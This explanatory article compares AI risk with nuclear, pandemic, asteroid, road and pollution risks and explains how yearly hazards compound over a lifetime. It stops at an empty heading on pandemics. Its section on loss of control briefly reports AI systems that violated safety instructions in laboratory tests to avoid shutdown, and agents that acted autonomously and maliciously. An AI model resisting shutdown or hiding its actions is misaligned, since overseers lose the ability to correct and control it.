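# Technological risk over a human lifetime and how AI compares with earlier dangers

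## What is being compared when AI is set beside earlier technological risks?

Technological risk is the chance that something people have made will kill them, either a few at a time, as cars do, or in numbers that could destroy a civilisation, as nuclear weapons might. Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence consists of comparisons with earlier risks. The best-known comparison is in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside its work on nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

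Hundreds of people signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts common knowledge. The statement gives no probability of extinction. This is understandable given that aim, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could not both sign a statement that included a figure. The statement also gives no period over which extinction might happen, and no baseline risk that humanity would face without AI.

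The signatories put AI and nuclear war on one list of priorities, but they did not claim that the two are equally dangerous. A fairly small risk can belong on such a list because few people are working on it or because it would be cheap to reduce. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That headline makes a claim about the size of the risk that does not follow from the sentence people signed.

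### One person's risk and civilisation's risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a given cause. Civilisational risk is the chance that society collapses or humanity ends. Car crashes add to individual risk and contribute essentially nothing to civilisational risk, because society carries on around the deaths. A big enough event counts in both, since the people it kills are individuals. If everyone faces the same exposure, the link is simple:

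one person's risk from the event = chance of the event × share of people it kills

In an example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate that an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a decade in a catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They start from a 17% chance that such a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. The world's population should stay under 9 billion until 2035, so the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, and 5/9 of 1.85% is about 1.03%. Allowing for the 6.45% of Americans who will die of other causes within the decade lowers this to roughly 1%.

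The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs don't all measure the same harm. Shulman and Thornley took their figures for AI and pandemics from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also permanent totalitarian rule, under which billions of people might live out their lives. Multiplying by 5/9 treats all of these outcomes as mass death, which raises the result. The calculation also leaves out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people but still allow recovery, which lowers it. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

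Ord's totalitarian case also shows that civilisational risk can exist with little or no individual risk. Someone told that AI carries a given risk of "existential catastrophe" therefore does not know their own chance of dying from it.

### Three endpoints

An endpoint is the harm that a probability refers to. The simplest is one person's death, such as an American dying in a car crash in the next ten years. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, often defined as 10% or more. An example is a nuclear war followed by a famine that kills billions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

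Writers define the threshold for a global catastrophe differently. Shulman and Thornley set it at 5 billion deaths, more than half of humanity. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at about a tenth of the world's population, counting everyone affected, whether or not they die. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number and refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A war that killed 2 billion people would meet the 10% threshold but not Shulman and Thornley's, so two forecasters who agreed entirely about the war could publish different risks of "global catastrophe".

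The meaning of "existential" also varies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that the 2022 act ties existential risk to extinction alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research, also counts outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Some researchers define extinction itself more broadly, as any fall in the human population below 5,000.

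Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no say over the future and no way to regain it. They argue that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to conditions that killed most others. Showing that AI could wreck the financial system, or even cause the worst disaster in history, does not explain why nobody would intervene in time or why no group would survive. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as institutions hand one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back.

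### Rates, totals and baselines

Five more terms describe quantities of risk. The volcanic example in the table uses Willis and colleagues' estimate that a supereruption, the largest class of eruption, happens about once every 15,000 years.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | The chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before | A supereruption: about 1 in 15,000 a year |
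| Cumulative risk | The chance that an event happens at least once over a stated period | A supereruption at some point in 80 years: about 0.5% |
| Baseline risk | The risk people would face without the technology in question, over the same period and for the same kind of harm | The chance, in a world without AI, of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
| Added risk | The difference between total risk with a technology and the baseline, after counting the dangers it removes | If AI raised that pandemic risk by 3 percentage points through new weapons and cut it by 1 point through better vaccines, the added risk would be 2 points |
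| Micromort | A one-in-a-million chance of death | A 1% chance of dying within a decade: 10,000 micromorts, or a little under three a day |

Comparing a hazard rate with a cumulative risk is misleading. The figure for the supereruption is about eighty times larger over a lifetime than over a year, for the same hazard.

Added risk is the quantity that matters for judging a technology, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the technology. It can be negative if the technology prevents more harm than it causes. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already sped up vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. Any deaths that such work prevents should be subtracted from the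 deaths AI might cause. A calculation that includes only new dangers will overstate the added risk by an amount that could be small or large.

### Natural and human-made risk

Willis and colleagues assessed six dangers: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Impacts and eruptions are natural risks whose hazard rates barely change within a human lifetime, and geologists can estimate from rocks and craters how often they happened in the past. People can lower these risks, for instance by learning to deflect asteroids, but they do little to raise them.

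Human-made risk depends on what people decide. The danger of nuclear war can rise or fall within days as relations between leaders change, and there is no long record from which to estimate a stable rate. Pandemics can be natural or human-made. There is strong evidence that natural outbreaks will become more common, but very little from which to judge the chance of one that starts with a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered germ. Willis and colleagues concluded from the six assessments that global catastrophic risk has been growing in recent years and will probably keep growing over the coming decade, mainly because of human activity. They made an exception for AI because they found too little empirical evidence and rigorous modelling to say with any confidence how much its risk was changing.

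The figure for asteroid risk is a frequency that scientists have measured, with some error, while the figure for AI risk is a judgement about machines and institutions that mostly do not exist yet. Both may appear as percentages, and the AI percentage may still be the best estimate available, but a reader should expect it to change much more as evidence comes in.

### How AI could cause mass harm

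*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise when AI spreads through a whole society. Grey and Segerie use similar categories. AI could lead to a global catastrophe mainly through deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI systems, or the worsening of other dangers such as war.

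In deliberate misuse, the system does what its user wants, which is to hurt people. The standard worry is biological weapons. Shulman and Thornley mention the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents and failed partly because it lacked expertise. An AI model that supplies expertise removes some of that obstacle. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is unclear how far practical barriers, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop an attacker. The United Nations panel has the same concern about novices in cybersecurity, fraud and financial manipulation, though it is much harder to picture fraud causing a global catastrophe than a pathogen doing so.

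Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it. The systems must have the capabilities to defeat human oversight, such as carrying out long plans and hiding what they are doing. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, which is more likely if training has given them goals that conflict with what people intended. And people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. None of these conditions requires a system to hate humans, and Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point, noting that more resources and continued operation could help a system towards almost any goal.

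Experts disagree sharply about this route. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. In July 2026, the UN panel reported that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. By September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) could cite recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These cases make it more believable that AI systems could have harmful propensities, but they are still far from showing a system that nobody can stop.

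Finally, AI could worsen dangers that already exist. Willis and colleagues found that it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The mechanism is clearest for nuclear war. Deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back after an attack. Shulman and Thornley note that new technology could put that ability in doubt, which would give a country a reason to strike first. AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers could have this effect.

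These routes make it possible to count the same catastrophe twice, a problem the 2023 statement leaves unaddressed when it lists AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate items. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus, an analyst of pandemics would count the outbreak as a pandemic, and an analyst of AI would count it as an AI disaster. Anyone who added their totals together would count the same deaths twice. Added risk avoids this problem because it measures how much lower the chance of the catastrophe would be without AI, regardless of how the catastrophe is classified.

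### What a comparison must state

A comparison between AI and another danger has a definite meaning only if it states four things:

- **Endpoint.** Both sides must refer to the same harm. A chance of extinction and a chance of dying on the road are both probabilities of death, but one of them includes everyone else's.
- **Period.** Shulman and Thornley's 17% a century and 1.85% a decade are the same estimate. Anyone who quoted the century figure for one danger and the decade figure for another would create a ninefold gap out of nothing.
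- **Population.** Their 1% is an average for US citizens alive today. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would not expose a farmer in New Zealand to the same risk as a resident of Washington.
- **Baseline.** The reader needs to know whether a figure is the total risk or the part that the technology adds, and what world without the technology the writer has in mind.

Few public comparisons specify exactly what they are comparing. Scribner quotes Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, who wrote of AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These remarks may not conflict because, as Scribner notes, "doom" means extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Both men might be right if nuclear war is the more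 likely event but AI is the more likely cause of extinction. To know whether they disagree, we would need to know which outcome each meant, over what period, for which population and against what baseline.

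## How do small yearly risks add up over a lifetime?

Someone who faces a 1% chance of disaster every year for 80 years does not face an 80% chance in total. The easiest way to get the right figure is to work out the chance of escaping. It is 99% for the first year, and 99% of 99%, or about 98%, for the first two. After 80 years it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, which comes to about 45%, so the chance that the disaster happens at some point is about 55%. For a hazard rate p that stays the same for n years:

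cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Adding up the yearly risks gives too high a figure because it applies each year's risk even to worlds where the disaster has already happened. If 10,000 copies of the world each face a 1% yearly risk, 100 suffer the disaster in the first year. That leaves 9,900, so 99 suffer it in the second. The error is tiny at first, but by the eightieth year fewer than half of the worlds remain unaffected. If the yearly risk is small enough that nearly all of them remain unaffected at the end, addition works well.

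| Hazard rate | 80 years by simple addition | True cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 55% |
| 2% | 160% | 80% |

If the yearly risks add up to s, and s is small, the true lifetime risk is lower than s by about s²/2. A sum of 10% is therefore too high by about half a percentage point, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about most of these hazards. A sum of 80% is far too high, and a sum of 160% is impossible as a probability because it exceeds 100%.

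The same problem arises when people convert a risk for a century into a yearly one. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, converted this to 0.71% a year. Dividing 50% by the 97 years remaining would have given 0.52%.

### Hazards that change

Most real hazards rise and fall. To handle this, multiply the chances of getting through each year, whatever they are, and subtract the result from 1. There is a convenient shortcut when the hazards are small. In that case 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), where e is the constant 2.718..., and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. So for hazards h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ:

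cumulative risk ≈ 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ))

Suppose a danger carries a risk of 2% a year for 20 years and then 0.2% a year for another 60. The hazards add up to 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, which gives a cumulative risk of about 41%. Most of it comes from the first 20 years. The cumulative risk depends only on the sum, so it would be the same if the 20 riskier years came last.

By the same formula, a temporary improvement does little against a lasting hazard. If the world removed a 1% yearly hazard for ten years and then let it return, the 80-year risk would fall from 55% to just over 50%. This is one reason to distinguish the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk over the whole future. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that focusing on cumulative risk instead of period risk is a common error in valuing work on existential risk.

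### A person can die only once

These formulas give the chance that an event happens. One person's chance of dying in it is lower, because something else may kill them first. Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. To solve it, take each year's hazard from the cause in question, multiply it by the chance that the person is still alive when the year begins, and add up the results:

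chance of dying from a cause = sum over all years of (chance of being alive × hazard from that cause)

Here addition is exact, since nobody dies in two different years.

If a person faces a 1% yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe and a 1% yearly chance of dying from anything else, then after 80 years there is about a 40% chance that they have died in the catastrophe, 40% that they have died from something else, and 20% that they are still alive. Ignoring the other causes of death would raise the estimate for the catastrophe to 55%.

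Real death rates are much higher in old age, so a person's chance of dying in a catastrophe depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose half of a group will have died of ordinary causes within 45 years. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the forty-fifth year would give each member, on average, a 5% chance of dying in it. The same danger next year would give them almost the full 10%. An 80-year risk is therefore roughly a newborn's risk, and a 50-year-old faces less of it. Shulman and Thornley's correction for Americans who would die of other causes within a decade was only about 6%, but over a whole lifetime this can be the largest correction in the calculation.

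None of this lowers the risk to civilisation, which doesn't die of old age on a human timetable.

### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the hazard has been a known number. Suppose instead that one expert is sure the hazard is 1% a year, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Both give a 1% chance of disaster next year. But over 80 years, the confident expert expects a 55% risk and the uncertain expert only 43%. The lower figure is the average of a 7.7% risk if the hazard is 0.1% and a 78.4% risk if it is 1.9%.

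Each further increase in a yearly risk adds less to the cumulative risk, because the cumulative risk can't go above 100%. Raising a yearly risk from 1% to 1.9% adds 23 percentage points to the 80-year risk, whereas lowering it from 1% to 0.1% removes nearly 48.

Years without a disaster are evidence that the hazard is low. If 80 such years went by, the uncertain expert should become about 81% confident that the hazard had been 0.1% a year, and should expect a risk of only 0.44% in the following year. The confident expert would still expect 1%. Uncertainty about the hazard makes a much larger difference over long periods. At a fixed 0.1% a year, humanity has about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. A 10% chance that the hazard will soon fall to almost nothing raises this to about 10%.

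Uncertainty about the yearly risk can raise the lifetime risk. The calculation holds the *average* hazard fixed, but in practice people often start from a best guess and then add their doubts, which raises the average. If an analyst's best guess is 0.1% a year, but they allow a 10% chance that the true figure is 2%, the 80-year risk is about 15%, compared with 7.7% if the best guess were certain. More than half of the 15% comes from the unlikely 2% case.

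Causes that carry over from one year to the next also need care. Each hazard in the formulas is the chance of disaster in a given year, provided that none has happened before. If those chances are right, so is the total. Errors arise when someone estimates this year's hazard and uses it for the next 79 years, as though the years were independent. Next year will have mostly the same weapons, the same rival governments and the same unknown facts about whether a given technology is controllable.

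As an extreme case, imagine a new machine with a 1% chance of a flaw that would make it destroy the world within a year. If it doesn't have the flaw, it is safe forever. The yearly risk is 1% in the first year and zero afterwards, so the 80-year risk is 1%, rather than the 55% that a constant yearly risk of 1% would produce. This is a pure transition risk, a danger faced once, while a standing nuclear arsenal is a state risk, which brings new chances of war every year. Shared causes can also push the yearly risk up over time. For example, a crisis that ends peacefully may leave both sides better armed and more suspicious. Assuming a constant rate can therefore overstate or understate the lifetime risk, and the only way to find out which is to look at what causes the danger.

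### From a rare event to one person's odds

An event that happens once in hundreds of thousands of years can still be a significant risk to an individual if it kills enough people. The best-known example is the risk from asteroids and comets, which Morrison, Chapman and Slovic analyzed in *The Impact Hazard* (1993) and Chapman and Morrison also presented in *Nature* in 1994.

From the craters on the Moon, they put the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe at about two per million years. The main killer would be dust. An object somewhat under 2 km across would throw enough of it into the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world, and they assumed that 1.5 billion people would die, a little over a quarter of the population at the time. Multiplying the frequency by that share gives one person's yearly risk:

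1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 2 million

Over 80 years this comes to 1 in 25,000. Morrison and colleagues added the risk from tsunamis caused by ocean impacts and estimated lifetime odds of about 1 in 20,000. They didn't know exactly how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests everywhere, and that uncertainty alone gave them a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The estimate implies an average of 3,000 deaths a year from the catastrophic impacts, although the actual number in almost every year is zero. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but it is so rare that it adds only about 50 deaths a year to the average. The impacts that most threaten humanity's survival therefore account for very little of one person's risk of being killed by an asteroid.

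Astronomers have since greatly lowered their estimate of the risk. By 2004 they had cut the long-run average to about 1,000 deaths a year, because they counted fewer large asteroids than before and thought it would take a bigger one to wreck the global climate. Telescope surveys had by then found more than half of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide, and calculations of their orbits showed that none of them would hit the Earth within a century. Astronomers expected the remaining risk to average about 150 deaths a year once the survey was nearly complete. At the population of the time, that is roughly a 1 in 500,000 chance of death per person over 80 years.

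The surveys reduced uncertainty about the asteroid hazard without deflecting any asteroids. The figure from the lunar craters was an average over all the asteroids that might exist, and astronomers replaced much of it with knowledge about particular asteroids. No one can predict a nuclear crisis or the behavior of an AI system the way astronomers calculate an orbit, so the uncertainty about those hazards is much harder to remove.

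### The car-crash comparison of 2016

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) made the most widely quoted comparison of extinction with everyday risk in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a Global Challenges Foundation report. They wrote that the British government's Stern Review had "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year" and that, if this was correct, extinction was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person.

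The report's arithmetic is correct, given its inputs. It put an American's chance of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395 a year, or 0.0106%. Over 80 years this comes to 0.85%, or 1 in 118, which is close to the lifetime odds of 1 in 102 calculated by the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, and reported in The Drive's *Lifetime Odds of Dying in a Car Crash at 1 in 102* (2018). An extinction hazard of 0.1% a year gives 7.7% over 80 years. Extinction is therefore 9.4 times as likely as a fatal car crash in a single year and about 9 times as likely over 80 years, so "more than five times" was, if anything, an understatement. If both hazards stay constant, death from other causes reduces both lifetime risks in the same proportion, and extinction remains 9.4 times as likely as a car crash to kill a person of any age.

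Writers who repeated the claim were less careful with the numbers. In *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, Geier (2016) wrote a lifetime chance of 1 in 120 as 1.2%, when it is 0.83%. In *Existential Risks Are More Likely to Kill You Than Terrorism*, Torres (2016) compared a 9.5% risk of extinction over 100 years with a 0.8% risk of a fatal crash over 80 years and concluded that extinction was "nearly 10 times" as likely, but the ratio of those figures is more than 11.

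These slips hardly matter compared with the problem of where the 0.1% came from. It comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British Treasury. Stern needed a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts because it arrives later. He thought it wrong to care less about people merely because they will be born later, but he gave their welfare slightly less weight because humanity might go extinct first. He therefore assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A benefit 100 years from now then counts for about 90% of the same benefit today, because there is a 9.5% chance that nobody will be there to receive it. A rate of 1% would have reduced this to 37% and made action on climate change look much less worthwhile.

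The number was reasonable for use in that model, but Stern had not measured anything. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced how people came to treat it as a finding. The text of the report said that Stern had "suggested" the figure, which was just about defensible, but a large pull-quote in the same report called it an "estimate". *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison on 29 April 2016, and a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only postulated the number.

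The report's authors published an erratum that linked to the critic's post and acknowledged that they should have been clearer that the figure was a modelling assumption. Cook (2016) noted in *The end is nigh!* that all this took only days. *The Atlantic* also corrected its article, but Sandman noticed that the correction gave the yearly chance as ".01", ten times too high. When Aird compiled the database of existential risk estimates four years later, he left out Stern's number because it was "not actually meant as an estimate".

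Sandman was forgiving about the substance and argued that the comparison might even be understated. The report defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and such events must be more common than extinction. But this doesn't mean that one person's risk of dying is higher, because most people would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe were 0.1%, an individual's risk of dying in it would be 0.01% a year, slightly less than the risk from cars. The same 0.1% therefore makes catastrophe nine times as deadly as driving if it is the chance of extinction, but only about as deadly if it is the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

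Stern's assumption can be replaced with an actual estimate. At a risk of about 1.1% per century, extinction would be as likely to kill an American as a car crash, and at about 5% it would be five times as likely. Published estimates fall on both sides of 5%. In Aird's database, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in 2019 was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, which makes it roughly as likely to kill an American as a car crash. The median answer at a 2008 conference of risk researchers in Oxford was 19%, which makes it more than twenty times as likely. Aird warned that many of the people who gave estimates had probably seen one another's, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it looks. There is also no record to check the estimates against because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out, anything that could end humanity has either been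 very improbable historically or never happened.

### Leigh's 1 in 6

The Australian politician Andrew Leigh revived the comparison in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* The book's publicity put a typical American's odds of dying in a catastrophe at 1 in 6, fifteen times the odds of dying in a car crash. The 1 in 6 is Toby Ord's figure for existential catastrophe over the coming century. Ord meant it as an estimate, so in that respect the comparison is better than the 2016 one.

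However, the two figures cover different periods. A ratio of fifteen implies lifetime odds of dying in a car crash of about 1 in 90, while Ord's figure covers 100 years. Spread evenly, his risk comes to about 14% over 80 years, which lowers the ratio to about twelve. The figures also measure different outcomes, because Ord's includes catastrophes that billions of people might survive. Even so, catastrophe would be at least as likely as a car crash to kill an American as long as at least a twelfth of Ord's risk consisted of outcomes that killed nearly everyone.

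The 1 in 6 figure is the weaker point. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist published after Leigh used the figure in a 2023 speech, compares it with a weather forecast. Anyone can check a forecaster's 1 in 6 chances of rain by looking back over many of them to see whether it rained about one time in six, but nobody can do this for the end of humanity. The data scientist would put the risk from AI much lower than Ord does, and no existing record could show which of them is right.

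Ord said his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude, so they could be several times too high or too low. If the true risk were a tenth of his figure, an American's chance of facing an existential catastrophe over 80 years would be about 1.3%, barely above Leigh's figure for cars.

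## What risks from nature and everyday technology did people face before AI?

An American born in 2024 has about a 1 in 101 chance of dying in a motor-vehicle crash, assuming the roads stay as dangerous as they were that year. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* gives this figure and puts the odds for pedestrians alone at 1 in 492. It gives no odds for airline or railway passengers because too few of them died in 2024. According to the Council's *Odds of Dying*, it calculates lifetime odds by dividing the US population by the year's deaths from each cause, then dividing the result by life expectancy, which was 79.0 years.

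Car crashes used to kill Americans at a much higher rate. In 1937, the peak year, 30.8 of every 100,000 Americans died in crashes, compared with 13.4 in 2023, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. At the 1937 rate, the risk of dying in a crash over 79 years would be about 1 in 41. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell even more, from 18.65 in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023, but the risk per person fell less because Americans now drive much more. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) that 36,640 people died in crashes in 2025. At that rate, the lifetime risk would be roughly 1 in 120, though NHTSA defines a road death more narrowly than the Council does.

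Work has become safer by an even larger factor. Accidental deaths fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997, according to *Improvements in Workplace Safety*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rate was 3.3 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), even though that count includes homicides and overdoses at work. Over a 45-year career, the risk of death is about 1 in 60 at the 1933 rate and about 1 in 670 at the 2024 rate. The bureau's *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* shows that the rate fell from 18.0 in 1970, or about 1 in 120 over a career, to 3.3 in 2013, so it has hardly changed in the past decade.

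Few of these deaths now involve the machines people associate with industrial accidents. Powered equipment that was running killed 213 American workers in 2024, while transport incidents killed 1,937. Averaged over the whole population, 213 deaths a year is a lifetime risk of death of about 1 in 20,000.

Air pollution kills far more people than either cars or machines. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths to it in 2023, about 1 in 8 worldwide. Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.9 million, smoke inside homes for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000, with some overlap. Because everyone eventually dies, a newborn's lifetime risk of dying from air pollution is also about 1 in 8 if that share stays the same.

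That figure is a world average, and 90% of the deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figure for cars. It also includes deaths from sources other than modern technology. Outdoor particles include desert dust, and much of the household smoke comes from wood and other solid fuels, which people burned for cooking long before they had engines. But even if modern fuel burning caused only a tenth of the deaths, the lifetime risk from it would be 1 in 80.

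### The deaths that technology prevents

These are gross risks. To get the net risk, we have to look at deaths from all causes. US life expectancy rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 76.8 in 2000 (CDC text reprinted in *Occupational Safety Recognized as One of the Top Ten Great Health Achievements*, 2011) and reached a record 79 in 2024 (CDC, *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline*, 2026). The age-adjusted death rate fell again in 2025, to a record low of 689.2 per 100,000 (Tsai, *Provisional Data*, 2026).

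The National Safety Council's *Where We've Been* reports that the overall death rate fell 64% between 1900 and 1992 and has fallen a further 21% since. The combined drop is about 72%, which implies that the rate was around 2,500 per 100,000 in 1900 and has fallen by about 1,800. Nobody can say exactly how much of the drop came from technology, such as vaccines and water treatment, and how much from higher incomes or better government. If technology accounts for only a tenth of the drop, it would still prevent about 180 deaths per 100,000 Americans each year, more than thirteen times as many as road crashes cause.

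Gains in safety can reverse. The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause* shows that the American accidental death rate has risen 71% since 1992, mainly because of opioid poisoning. Americans are now more likely to die from an accidental opioid overdose, with lifetime odds of 1 in 84, than in a car crash.

A more basic limit of using mortality statistics to judge technology is that they come from years without a nuclear war or comparable disaster, so they include no deaths from such disasters. A technology could lower the death rate every year for a century while adding a small yearly chance of killing nearly everyone.

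### What 200,000 years of survival can show

For natural dangers, there is a much longer record. Scientists could try to estimate the natural risk of extinction by adding up asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards, but they would miss any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by starting from the time that humanity has already survived. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. If natural causes carry a constant extinction rate μ per year, the shortcut for small hazards gives:

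chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about e^(−14), or roughly one in a million. Such luck is hard to believe, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about e^(−2.3), or 10%. Surviving would then be lucky but not absurd, so the true rate is probably lower than this too, but we can be much less confident of that.

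The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the rate is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the rate is that high is a different quantity, because it also depends on what someone believed before looking at the fossils. A person who began by treating all rates as equally likely would end up with a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000, while someone who began by expecting a low rate would end up with a smaller chance.

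Older starting points give tighter limits:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

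An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.09% over 80 years, less than a tenth of an American's risk from cars. Even the very cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 a year adds up to under 0.6%. If the annual rate varied, these limits apply to its average.

Survivorship bias could make these limits too strict. Only a species that survived can study its own history, so a long record might reflect luck that every observer must have had. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that humans also had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could examine the record. If that step happens at random, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because under a high extinction rate, the few lineages that passed the step would mostly have done so unusually fast, and they would look back on a short history.

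The objection holds if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer sees a long record of human survival whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timescale is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to have varied greatly.

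Other evidence is consistent with the limits. Fossil estimates for mammals reach about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or roughly 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species, and *Homo erectus* lasted for over 1.7 million years. Supereruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits because, by one estimate, they happen about every 17,000 years. But human communities in South Africa thrived through the largest of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago, and there is little sign that most other great apes declined.

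### Why the limit does not cover new technology

The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nobody 100,000 years ago could have died in a nuclear war, so surviving that period is no evidence about nuclear weapons. These weapons have existed for about 80 years, and humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long if the risk of extinction from them were almost 3% a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction over the next 80 years would be 90%. For a technology five years old, the corresponding rate is about 37% a year, so surviving those five years rules out only very high rates.

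Modern conditions can also worsen natural dangers, as when aircraft spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The old record still provides a baseline for judging these dangers. Anyone who believes that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern life has multiplied the natural risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold.

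The short record of human-made risk sets no limit on it, but that doesn't establish that it is higher than natural risk, because a new danger can also be tiny. Human-made risk may well be higher. *Anthropogenic existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the general belief and quotes Toby Ord's view that humanity faces "about a thousand times more anthropogenic risk" than natural risk over the next century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that human-made risks are probably greater, but they acknowledge that judging this takes far more speculation.

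### How often pandemics happen

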